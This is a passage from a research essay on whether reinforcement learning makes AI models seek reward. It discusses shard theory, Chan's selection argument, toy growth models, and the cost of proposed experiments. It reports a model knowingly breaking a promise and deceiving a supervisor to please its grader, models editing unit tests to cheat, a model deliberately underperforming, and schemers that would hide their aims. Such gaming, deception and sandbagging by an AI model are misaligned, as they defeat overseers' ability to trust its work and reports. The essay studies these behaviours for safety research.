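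The model's written reasoning in one run shows how it can reach such a decision. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up honestly, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such reasoning is.

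### Checks on models with known tendencies

A measure that always pointed to the grader would also have produced some of these results. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for the chosen authority, kept the runs in which it did so, and had it rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own aim. They then trained the model on the runs with the rewritten reasoning.

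On short Python problems, the measure identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. The training had at least moved the model towards users. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it also means the method has not been shown to detect a preference for users reliably.

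Models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained provide a better check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the unit tests accepted. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for the other model, Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b began seeking reward faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5.

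The documents never mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the cheating models also changed their programming style to suit the grader. Something more general seems to have changed, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

### What could produce a false result

The grader gap may have grown only because the late o3 checkpoint remembers the documents more readily. On ten of the 14 task sets, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint mentioned the implanted preferences in about 1 percent and the late one in about 11 percent. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But this left them at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten task sets, and none on several. The gaps between the other authorities changed less, which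 is better evidence against the memory explanation, unless reinforcement learning made the model better at recalling facts about graders in particular.

The finetuning may also change more than the intended belief. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same project, reports that the researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn what it knew if it scored too high on a benchmark. The model sometimes concluded that this had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well, so it did badly on purpose. Researchers could check for such side effects by giving the model the same varied prompts before and after finetuning and looking for differences that the new belief can't explain. The project's researchers have not yet done this on a large scale.

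The evidence for growth also comes from a single reinforcement learning run, and each rate comes from a single finetuned model. To see how much the rates vary between finetunings, Højmark and colleagues repeated one finetuning five times on a smaller model, and the results differed by no more than 6 points. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain a gap of 78 points. The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret, because the finetuning might have failed to make the model use the information in the documents. The researchers needed many attempts to find a method that worked.

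### Comparing the results with Turner's forecasts

The results show reward-seeking, but they don't come close to proving Turner wrong.

| Condition | Do the results meet it? |
|---|---|
| Chooses reward over task completion more than 70 percent of the time, across diverse tasks | Not tested directly |
| Comes from standard reinforcement learning | Largely, for o3 |
| Tries to influence the reward signal itself | No for o3, arguable for Redwood's models |
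| Occurs without AI-related text, survives the removal of stereotypes, or comes from reinforcement learning alone | Not shown |

The 87 percent figure doesn't count toward the 70 percent threshold, because in that condition breaking the promise both finishes the task and earns the reward. The more relevant figure is the 9 percent of runs in which a model that believed the grader rewards honesty broke its promise. In the other 91 percent, it gave up a task that it believed the leadership wanted finished. Turner could still say that an honest report of failure had become the task, and two tests of honesty are not a diverse set of tasks. The style experiments don't bear on this condition, since the model can write a working program in either style.

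The o3 run meets Turner's condition about training fairly well. Its checkpoints had been trained with reinforcement learning for capability, and the later documents described the grader without telling the model to obey it. But the grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b learned from demonstrations, which the condition excludes.

As for tampering, the o3 model deceived a supervisor in the story, not the process that assigned its reward. Redwood's models did rewrite the files that determined their reward. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the tests are part of the task or part of the reward function, which Turner's conditions do not specify. Training also rewarded these edits directly, so the models may have learned to edit tests as a way to complete tasks.

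All the o3 checkpoints started from the same pretraining, so pretraining text about AI can't by itself explain why they differ. But reinforcement learning may have strengthened reward-related thoughts that came from that text, as Turner now expects. To test whether the text is necessary, researchers would need a model trained without it, or one from which they had reliably removed the stereotypes about AI.

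Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a more direct test of tampering, which it calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it expects developers will then decide not to deploy it.

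A refusal would be weaker evidence than an acceptance. The model may not believe the offer, since developers could interrupt the model and train against what it did. A schemer might also refuse in order to keep its chance of influence after training. Developers could build a record of keeping their word to models, but if they trained models to behave well in honest tests, the models might learn that such offers are never honest.

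### A shard that seeks reward

The o3 results still count against the simplest version of shard theory. If the model valued only things that had accompanied reward, such as working programs, new beliefs about the grader should have had little effect on its choices. Before these results appeared, Turner added a 2025 note to the 2022 essay saying that reinforcement learning may well strengthen thoughts about reward in pretrained models. A shard directed at reward would explain why the late checkpoint followed the grader. However, the revised theory allowed this outcome without predicting it, so the results give it little support.

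Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as dependent on context, which is close to describing it as a shard. In their example, a model in ordinary conversation may rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning environments. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

The uneven results across tasks can't confirm it, because the models also recalled the documents less often in some tasks than in others. Even with equal recall, a difference between tasks wouldn't be enough. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that a model might learn that graders check for different things in different settings. A model that wanted reward everywhere would then behave differently in each setting only because its beliefs about the graders differed.

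A better experiment would therefore control the model's beliefs while changing its surroundings. The researchers would implant the belief that the same grader scores programming and an activity unlike anything in the model's reinforcement learning, such as planning a garden. They would also need a version of the experiment in which the model believes nobody scores its programming. The choice of style should be equally easy in every case, and the researchers should ask the model during the task what the grader prefers, to confirm that it remembers.

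| Situation | General pursuit of reward | Reward-directed shard | Habit of using styles linked with graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of task, with a grader | Large gap | Large gap | Large gap |
| Unfamiliar kind of task, with the same grader | Large gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Familiar kind of task, without a grader | No gap | No gap | Large gap |

A large gap on unfamiliar tasks would rule out a narrow shard. Shard theorists might reply that training on many kinds of task had produced a shard that is active in almost every context. But then contextual activation would no longer distinguish that shard from a general goal of getting reward.

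Under shard theory, even a widely active shard should have to compete with others. To test this, researchers could hold constant the reward the model expects and increase what it must give up to get it, from a preferred style of quotation marks to a promise and then to the safety of a third party. An agent that cares almost only about reward should follow the grader at every level. If several values share control, the agent should follow the grader less often as the choice brings more of them into play. The test requires the model to expect the reward at every level, but a sensible model might doubt that the grader would reward serious harm, since real graders rarely do.

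These comparisons would not show why a model wants reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes measuring whether a model's behavior depends on how much it believes graders can affect its long-term plans. If it stops pleasing a grader once it believes the grader has no power over those plans, it was probably seeking approval as a means to further them. According to the same post, current models are more likely to want approval for its own sake, but the results so far fit both explanations.

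### A visible reward for agents trained from scratch

Agents trained from random weights have never read about AI, so testing them would avoid the influence of such text. The experimenter has to give them another way to learn about reward. One option is to make reward part of the maze by adding a meter, a row of lights along one edge of the picture that shows how much reward the agent has just received. The training program reads the reward from this meter, so anything that fills the meter gives the agent reward.

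In most training episodes, the agent is in an ordinary maze and fills the meter by reaching the cheese. The other episodes take place in practice rooms with a patterned floor, two switches and no cheese. Only one switch fills the meter, and the experimenter chooses again every ten episodes which one it is, as with the rewarded object on grey floors in the two-context design. The agent again has a memory, so it can learn from the meter which switch currently fills it.

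The experimenter freezes the agent's weights and puts cheese and a switch in the same maze for the first time. For the first few episodes, the experimenter blocks one route and then the other, so that the agent reaches both objects and sees whether each one fills the meter. After that, both routes are open and equally long. In half the sessions only the cheese fills the meter, as usual, and in the other half only the switch does.

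| What fills the meter | Agent that pursues reward | Agent that values cheese | Agent with a habit of pressing switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Switch |
| Switch | Switch | Cheese | Switch |

The counterpart of the grader gap is how often the agent chooses the switch when only the switch gives reward, minus how often it does so when only the cheese gives reward. An agent that chose the switch 85 percent of the time in the first case and 5 percent in the second would have a gap of 80 points. An agent that always went for the cheese, or always pressed the switch, would have a gap of zero. The experimenter can also move the reward from one to the other halfway through a session. An agent that pursues reward should change its choice within a few episodes.

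An agent that keeps going to cheese that gives no reward may not have learned that the switch gives reward. To check this, the experimenter removes the cheese from some ordinary mazes and puts in two switches, only one of which gives reward. If the agent soon settles on the right switch in these mazes, but elsewhere prefers unrewarded cheese to a rewarded switch, its choice reflects what it values and not a failure to learn.

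Comparing the agent's choices on patterned and plain floors can reveal a reward-directed shard. The practice rooms have taught the agent to follow the meter, but perhaps only on patterned floors, so the experimenter repeats the choice between cheese and a switch on both patterned and plain floors. A gap of 80 points on patterned floors and zero on plain ones would suggest that the agent has a value for reward that is active only where following the meter used to earn reward. An equally large gap on both would favour general pursuit of reward.

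The case where only the switch gives reward is almost exactly the choice in Turner's definition. Pressing the switch also changes the stored value that the training program reads as the reward, which is one of Turner's examples of influencing the reward signal. He could object that the practice rooms taught the agent to press the switch. The experimenter should therefore find the smallest amount of practice that lets agents follow the meter, and use switches of a new shape and colour in the test. A result in mazes alone would not cover the diverse tasks that Turner requires.

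An agent may also come to value the lights themselves. To test this, the experimenter can add a decoy meter that lights up at random throughout training and never delivers reward, then offer one switch that fills the decoy and another that fills the real meter. An agent drawn to any row of lights will choose the two equally often. An agent that prefers the real meter might still value that particular object instead of reward. The experimenter can check by resuming training in the practice rooms, with the decoy now delivering the reward instead of the real meter, until the agent chooses the decoy there. The experimenter then freezes the weights again and offers the same choice in ordinary mazes. An agent that values the old meter as an object should keep filling it, while one that pursues reward should now fill the decoy.

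Turner's withdrawn argument about early training still applies to these agents, and varying the order of their training would test it. Some agents would spend their first three million steps in cheese mazes before entering the practice rooms, while others would start in the practice rooms. If an agent's first values tend to last, those that started with cheese should keep choosing it when it no longer brings reward, and more of those that started with the switches should pursue reward. If both groups follow the meter equally well in the end, early ignorance of reward does not protect an agent from pursuing it later.

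## When varied training should produce reward-seeking

An agent trained only in cheese mazes can earn full reward by caring about cheese, but that won't help it much with programming or customer service if its training includes those too. For this reason, Lawrence Chan argued in his 2022 list of shard theory's theses that the more varied the training is, the more it should favour agents that pursue reward.

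### Chan's selection argument

Reinforcement learning selects for agents that earn high reward on their training tasks. A proxy fully survives this selection only if it correlates with reward in every task, so each added task eliminates some proxies. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate proxies has an even chance of doing so in any given task. One task leaves about 500, five leave about 31, and ten leave about one. An agent that works out what the grader rewards and aims at that loses no reward as tasks are added.

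Chan drew on research into distributionally robust optimization, where rebalancing the groups in the training data and retraining generally stops a network from relying on misleading features. He also expected varied training to remove most of the idiosyncratic values an agent picks up early, unless the agent is deceiving its trainers. His argument therefore challenges shard theory's claim about path dependence as well as its claim about reward.

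One critic replied that selection can act only on what training produces. Wolves with sniper rifles would outcompete other wolves, but no series of mutations leads to them. Likewise, an agent has to reason about a grader before training can reinforce that reasoning, though language models already reason this way.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that developers don't want reward hacking and would design the training to avoid it. Chan answered that developers would need a second measure of success to judge their designs, so the whole process would select for agents that do well on both measures.

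### Many local values or one general aim

A shard theorist can accept that few proxies work in every task and still reject the conclusion that varied training should produce reward-seeking, because an agent can have more than one proxy. It can value cheese in mazes, working programs in programming tasks and satisfied customers in customer service. If each value is active only where it helps, the agent can score as well as one that pursues reward. Redwood Research allows for this in its category of kludges, but also gives a reason to expect a single goal, which is that a pattern of thought that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than one that applies only in mazes.

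If the two kinds of agent score equally well, the starting point matters a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from a research group that studies how models enter reinforcement learning, treats training as a competition between strategies. Each strategy $i$ has a score $\eta_i$ that determines its probability $w_i$, and the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

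where $r_i$ is the strategy's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all strategies. If an agent acts on local values in 10 percent of its attempts and seeks reward in 1 percent, and both earn the same, the score for local values rises ten times as fast. The more common strategy thus becomes even more dominant. Since reward-seeking usually starts out rare, a tie favours the shard theorist.

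Training can eventually favor a behavior that earns more reward, even if the agent seldom tries it at first. In one of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. An agent that seldom cheats at first learns to do honest work, but with enough further training it learns to cheat. Chan's argument therefore holds only if reward-seeking earns more than the local values do, at least for a while.

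Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved both results for fixed strategies. They also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing Chan's argument. They finetuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate a mixture of 20 policies answering multiple-choice questions. Each question carried one of six labels, A to F. Each policy answered correctly under three labels, refused under the other three, and included its name in every answer.

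The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers under labels A, D and F. Only one policy, called ADF, answered under all three, and its probability rose to 1. The model's accuracy rose to about 60 percent under those labels and fell to zero under the others, although the questions were the same.

The model settled on the one policy that worked throughout training, even though it could have earned as much reward by combining policies, for instance by answering as ABC under label A and as DEF under labels D and F. This result supports the idea that selection favours widely useful patterns. However, the finetuning had taught the model to use every name under every label, so rewarding a name under one label could easily make the model use it more under the others. Separately learned local values might not be linked in this way. None of the policies involved reasoning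 about reward, and the number of rewarded labels was always three, so the experiment can't show whether training on more tasks makes reward-seeking more likely.

### A model with a critical number of environments

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, turns the question into a small mathematical model. It sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share that do, $s$ their average reward (the reward-seeking skill), and $\ell$ the average reward of the rest (the local skill). The expected reward is

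$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

The model represents $p$ by its log-odds $z$, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and a small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. If training changes $z$ in proportion to its effect on expected reward, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)\,(s-\ell)$$

Reward-seeking therefore grows only while it earns more than the local skill does, and it grows very slowly while it is rare. For the same difference in skill, $z$ changes about 25 times as fast when $p$ is 50 percent as when $p$ is 1 percent.

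Both skills improve with practice. With $y$ as the log-odds of $\ell$, the same reasoning gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

The reward-seeking skill follows the same rule with $p$ in place of $1-p$. *Physics of RL* calls the constants $\alpha$ learnabilities. They determine how fast each quantity changes for a given amount of practice and incentive. At first nearly all the practice goes to the local skill, so reward-seeking has to become common before the local skill catches up. In a single environment, this can happen if the reward-seeking skill starts far enough ahead or is much easier to learn.

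Training in several environments can change how fast reward-seeking grows relative to local skills, because learning in one environment can transfer to others. If $N$ environments are alike and a fraction $c$ of each change carries over to every other one, the effective learnability becomes $\alpha\,[1+(N-1)c]$. A habit of working out what the grader rewards might transfer widely, while knowledge of one maze might not transfer at all. In that case, each added environment speeds up the growth of reward-seeking but not of local skills.

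The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose reward-seeking attempts always earn 0.9, the local skill starts at 0.1, and all learnabilities are 1. Half of any change in the tendency to seek reward carries over to each other environment, and local skills don't transfer. Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating until the local skill also reaches 0.9 gives

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p} + \ln\frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p)} = 10.63\,\left[1+\frac{N-1}{2}\right]$$

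where $p_0$ is the share of reward-seeking attempts at the start and $p$ is the share when the skills are equal. For $p_0 = 1$ percent, the results are:

| Number of environments | Share of reward-seeking attempts when the skills are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 percent |
| 10 | 2.4 percent |
| 15 | 5.9 percent |
| 18 | 34 percent |
| 19 | 94 percent |
| 20 | More than 99.9 percent |

The jump between 15 and 20 environments happens because reward-seeking grows faster the more common it becomes. If the two skills start out equal and can improve equally fast, the one practiced in more than half of all attempts will pull ahead. The critical number of environments is therefore 19.

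The critical number is almost inversely proportional to the starting tendency. It is 189 for a starting share of 0.1 percent and 1,883 for 0.01 percent, so the plot is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Physics of RL* also reports such a line, and a qualitatively similar one in simulations where the environments differ in starting skill, learnability and similarity to each other.

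The critical number is very sensitive to how well local skills transfer. If 5 percent of each improvement in a local skill carries over, the critical number in the example rises from 19 to about 500. At 10 percent, no number of environments is enough, because the advantage from transfer cannot exceed a factor of 5 and reward-seeking requires a factor of 9.7. So in this model, varied training leads to reward-seeking only when reasoning about reward has some value from the start and transfers much better than the alternatives.

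### Objections to the model

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. The model assumes that an attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, that effects from different environments add up, that both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, and that improving one skill has no effect on the other.

One commenter questioned this last assumption because reward-seeking might be parasitic on local skill. A programmer who knows exactly what the tests check must still be able to write the program. If reasoning about the grader adds nothing to that ability, training would not favour it. But the dependence could also help reward-seeking. In a variant that *Physics of RL* mentions, local learning improves the reward-seeking attempts but not the other way round, which makes reward-seeking easier to reach. An agent that uses everything it knows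 about programming and also guesses correctly what the tests check will outperform one that relies on programming knowledge alone, for as long as the guesses earn extra reward.

The same commenter objected that the model leaves out how hard skills are to learn and how much reasoning they require. Learning one general skill may be much easier than learning a separate skill for every environment, so training could produce reward-seeking no matter how rare it was at first. Reasoning about graders also makes every attempt longer, which matters when training penalizes long answers. In the illustration, a penalty of 0.1 for each reward-seeking attempt raises the critical number from 19 to 24. The penalty would matter more once the local skills were fully learned, because reward-seeking would then get less reward than those skills.

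The equations also aren't specific to reward. Arithmetic and the habit of rereading the instructions transfer between environments too, and if either gives an early advantage, the model predicts that varied training will favour it in the same way. Chan's argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic is not a goal and an agent still needs something to aim at. But "do what the instructions ask" is a goal, and it works wherever the grader checks that the instructions were followed. A reward-seeker does better only where the grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask for, or where the grader is easier to understand than the instructions.

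The post's author and a commenter also disagreed about what counts as reward-seeking. The author explained that the model covers any agent that thinks about the grading process and optimizes for it, even one that behaves perfectly well. The commenter objected that this conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something it can change. Under the author's definition, crossing the critical number need not produce a reward optimizer in Turner's sense or meet his condition about tampering.

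### The aims that varied training might favour

Even if varied training favours a general aim, that aim need not be reward. Redwood Research describes several kinds of fitness-seeker that could do equally well in training.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the current episode to score highly. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about what reinforces the action it is taking now, which in reinforcement learning is the return

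$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker and a return-on-the-action seeker behave identically however many such tasks they train on. They behave differently when developers grade each step separately. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point on its first step to gain 3 on its second, and the second step's points don't count towards the first step's return. The reward-on-the-episode seeker accepts the trade because it gains 2 points overall, but the return-on-the-action seeker declines it because the first step's return would fall.

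A deployment influence seeker wants developers to choose it for use after training, and will give up reward if that helps. It would behave well in an honest test because taking the reward would expose it. A schemer can score just as well, but it also has to remember that it wants to be selected only to serve some later goal. Training never uses that extra reasoning, so Redwood Research suggests it may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

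These aims are hard to tell apart in practice. One commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argued that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would have followed such obvious reward hints, since a schemer or a deployment influence seeker would have ignored them to avoid detection. The post's author replied that the o3 checkpoint often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended it to follow the hint. The author added that such minor misbehaviour would not have delayed deployment anyway. Finding a critical number of environments would therefore support Chan's view that selection favours a general aim, but it would not show which one.

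### The diversity sweep

No one appears to have published a test of the model. Geodesic lists the number and diversity of training tasks as an open extension of its own work. Højmark and colleagues studied a single run, so their results can't show what effect a different range of tasks would have had.

*Physics of RL* suggests starting with small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity. The experimenter needs a pool of perhaps 100 environments in which clues about the grader make the task easier. For example, the instructions might leave the answer format open, while a file in the working directory shows which format scores best. The experimenter can then train on random subsets of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 environments, which varies the diversity without changing what a typical task looks like.

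The experimenter can set the starting tendency at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent by finetuning on a few examples of reasoning about the grader. To vary transfer, the experimenter can build one pool from closely related programming tasks and another from tasks with little in common. This will change the transfer of both local skills and reward-seeking, so the experimenter has to measure both by training on one environment and testing on the others.

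The experimenter also needs to measure the skills separately before the main runs. Barzdukas and colleagues checked each of their policies by writing the first words of the answer, so that the language model continued as a particular policy. An experimenter could start some answers with a thought about the grader and others with a thought about the task, then compare the scores. With these measurements, the experimenter can use the model to predict the critical number for each condition and publish the predictions in advance.

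Using more environments usually means more training, which could produce a spurious threshold. One version of the experiment should therefore fix the total number of attempts, and another should fix the number per environment. Both should train until scores stop rising. Chance can also affect which strategy gets ahead when reward-seeking is rare at first. If the agent initially seeks reward in 0.1 percent of attempts, a batch of 500 will contain no reward-seeking about 61 percent of the time. Large batches and repeated runs near the predicted threshold help with this.

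After training, the experimenter should test the agents in unfamiliar environments. The reward hints from *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* take little enough compute to use at every checkpoint, and contrastive document finetuning can check the final agents more thoroughly. Counting thoughts about the grader isn't enough to show reward-seeking, because a model can understand its grader without trying to please it. Researchers found in 2026 that models trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests learned to predict what the tests would accept before they began to cheat regularly. The models kept this ability when a better reward suppressed the cheating.

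The sweep also needs a comparison strategy that is general but not aimed at reward, such as restating what the user wants before starting work. The model should start out as likely to use this strategy as to reason about the grader, and both should help equally in the chosen environments. If both strategies spread equally as the number of environments grows, varied training favours general strategies whether or not they aim at reward.

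| Result | Counts against |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking takes over near the predicted number of environments, and the agents then follow the grader in unfamiliar tasks at the expense of their local values | Shard theory |
| Reward-seeking stays rare well beyond the predicted number, although it started with an advantage and transferred better than local skills | Chan's argument |
| Reward-seeking takes over, but only in tasks like those in training | Neither |
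| Reward-seeking stays rare where it had no advantage or transferred poorly | Neither |

The first result would count against shard theory's claims that values rarely concern reward and that each is active only in some contexts. Shard theorists might reply that the agent has one very general shard. To test whether that shard competes with others, the experimenter can give agents from both sides of the threshold a choice between what the grader rewards and something their local values favour, such as a working program. If local values survive above the threshold, agents above it should sometimes choose the working program over reward.

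The second result would be hard to dismiss as a product of too little variety in training, because the experimenter would have predicted the critical number from measurements and gone well beyond it. But the prediction also depends on the toy model. If the prediction failed, the experimenter should first check whether the model correctly predicts how reward-seeking grows in single environments. If it doesn't, the equations may be wrong rather than Chan's argument.

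## What a decisive experiment would cost

The experiments proposed so far would cost between a few hundred and a few million dollars in computing, depending mainly on how much it costs to train each agent and how many agents are needed.

### Why each trained agent counts once

Test episodes take little compute, so an experimenter can run thousands of them. But all of one agent's episodes share the same starting weights and training history, so they show only what that agent prefers. For a claim about what kind of agents a reinforcement schedule tends to produce, each trained agent counts as only one observation.

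In an experiment from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference in performance between the groups (p = 0.0016), even though they differed only in their seeds.

Suppose an experimenter trains one agent on each of two schedules and tests both in 10,000 mazes. One agent chooses the cheese 50 percent of the time and the other 65 percent. If each maze counted as an independent observation, the difference would be about 22 standard errors. But suppose that agents trained on the same schedule vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between two such agents then has a standard deviation of 15√2, or 21 points. They would differ by 15 points or more about 48 percent of the time, so the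 result provides almost no evidence about the schedules.

### How many agents the experimenter needs

The usual formula for the number of agents per group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds and $\Delta$ is the shift to detect. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. A shift in preference from 50 to 65 percent makes $\Delta$ 15 points. If $\sigma$ is also 15 points, $n$ is 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

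*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, applies the same formula to a seed-to-seed deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per group, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Halving the shift quadruples the number of agents needed, so detecting a 7.5-point shift in the maze example would take about 63 per group.

Two corrections slightly raise the figure of 16 agents per group. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, and estimating it from small groups adds one agent. Testing each agent in only 100 mazes also adds noise, which raises the variance from 225 to about 247 squared points and brings the total to 19 agents. With 1,000 mazes per agent, 17 would be enough. Using 20 per group therefore leaves a small margin for failed runs.

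Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that such calculations can mislead when the data violate a test's assumptions. That could easily happen here, because maze agents sometimes learn opposite preferences from the same training. If every agent always chose one object or always chose the other, the standard deviation would be close to 50 points, and detecting a shift from 50 to 65 percent would take about 170 agents per group.

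A pilot can reveal such a split, but it estimates $\sigma$ only roughly. If ten pilot agents have a standard deviation of 15 points, the true value could plausibly be from 10 to 27 points, and the experiment would need between 9 and 53 agents per group. The experimenter should therefore plan for a $\sigma$ above the pilot's estimate.

Copying agents saves computing but gives less independent evidence. Brown and Young's 96 two-stage agents without distractors all came from copies of 12 first-stage agents. In a crossover experiment, every agent should have its own first stage, starting from new random weights.

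### Small mazes

The estimates below use two hourly prices for an H100, a common data-centre graphics processor (GPU). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a market price of $2.82, and Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists $4.50 for on-demand rental. The estimates exclude researchers' pay, which would probably exceed computing costs in all the cheaper experiments.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents for 3 million steps per stage. If every two-stage agent started from a copy of an existing one, each agent required only one new stage, for a total of about 0.9 billion steps. Testing may have taken even more steps. The choice tests comprised 298 × 276 × 100, or 8.2 million, episodes. The agents ignored most objects, and an episode lasts the full 200 moves if the agent reaches neither object, so the tests could have taken up to 1.6 billion steps. A test step takes less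 compute than a training step because it involves no weight updates.

Brown and Young don't report hardware time, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed 40 GPU-minutes per maze agent. At that rate, 298 stages would take about 200 GPU-hours, or $560 to $890 at H100 prices. The actual cost would probably be lower, since such small networks run well on cheaper hardware.

The order experiment described earlier has three groups (red first, black first and mixed) and a shared final stage. With 20 agents per group and three stages per agent, it would take 180 stages, 540 million steps and 120 GPU-hours, which would cost $340 to $540.

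Mazes are also cheap enough for the experimenter to show that order has no effect. This requires ruling out any effect larger than a stated margin, not just failing to detect one. It takes about 18 agents per group for a margin of 15 points and about 155 for a margin of 5 points. With two orders and three stages, the 5-point test comes to 620 GPU-hours, or $1,750 to $2,790.

An order effect that small after the shared final stage would count heavily against shard theory's claim of lasting path dependence, at least for these agents. Experiments in mazes with a reward meter could also falsify the claim that agents trained from scratch do not come to pursue reward. But no maze result can show how values develop in an agent that plans far ahead or reads text.

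### Survival and crafting games

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, so that the game and the agent's training both run on a GPU. In their simpler version, Craftax-Classic, a PPO agent plays a billion steps in 51 minutes on one GPU and earns 90 percent of the possible reward. That is over 300 times as many steps as in one of Brown and Young's stages, and it takes about as long as Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed to train one maze agent. The speed comes from running up to 4,096 copies of the game at once and from giving the agent a list of numbers instead of a picture.

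The three-group order experiment would therefore cost little more here than in mazes. With a billion steps per stage, its 180 stages would take 153 GPU-hours, or $430 to $690. The game runs about ten times slower with pictures, which could raise the price to $6,900.

The agent's competence limits the experiment. The full version of Craftax has nine floors and 65 achievements, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent averaged only 18 percent of the maximum reward. A choice test on such an agent would have the same problem as the Minecraft observation, so the experimenter should use Craftax-Classic.

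Craftax-Classic rewards an agent the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. The experimenter could use this to test whether an agent keeps valuing steps that no longer bring reward. The agent would train first with the ordinary rewards, then with a reward only for collecting diamonds. Because the program exposes the whole state of the game, the experimenter could then start the agent well fed, with an iron pickaxe, between a diamond and a tree. An agent that valued only diamonds would have no reason to go to the tree.

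This experiment would test the objection that only weak agents keep several proxies. The experimenter would vary the length of the first stage so that some agents start the second stage far more skilled than others. The unified-goal account would gain support if the skilled agents went straight for the diamond while the weaker ones still chopped wood, and lose support if even the most skilled agents gave up reward to chop wood.

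### A language model that has not read about AI

Turner's second forecast depends partly on whether reward optimization would appear in a model trained without text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained the closest published models, which have 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $56,000 to $90,000. For one model they removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data.

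When told that it was an AI assistant, the filtered model chose the misaligned answer on 31 percent of one set of two-option questions, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. This supports Turner's premise that models behave the way their training text describes AI behaving. But later training can change the effect of such text. A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI gave more misaligned answers than the ordinary model at first, but fewer after both received the same further training.

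The filter also left basic knowledge of AI in place, so the model doesn't strictly meet Turner's condition. Models trained only on old text come closer. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on text from 1700 to 1913, for about 140 billion tokens in total. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

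Neither paper gives its hardware time, but training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Scaling from Tice and colleagues' figure gives

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{7.24 \times 140}{6.9 \times 550} \approx 5{,}300$$

Pretraining the 1913 model would take an estimated $15,000 to $24,000 of H100 time. The same calculation gives about 17,800 H100-hours for talkie, or $50,000 to $80,000. The teams that trained these models have all released them, so an experimenter can start from one without paying for pretraining.

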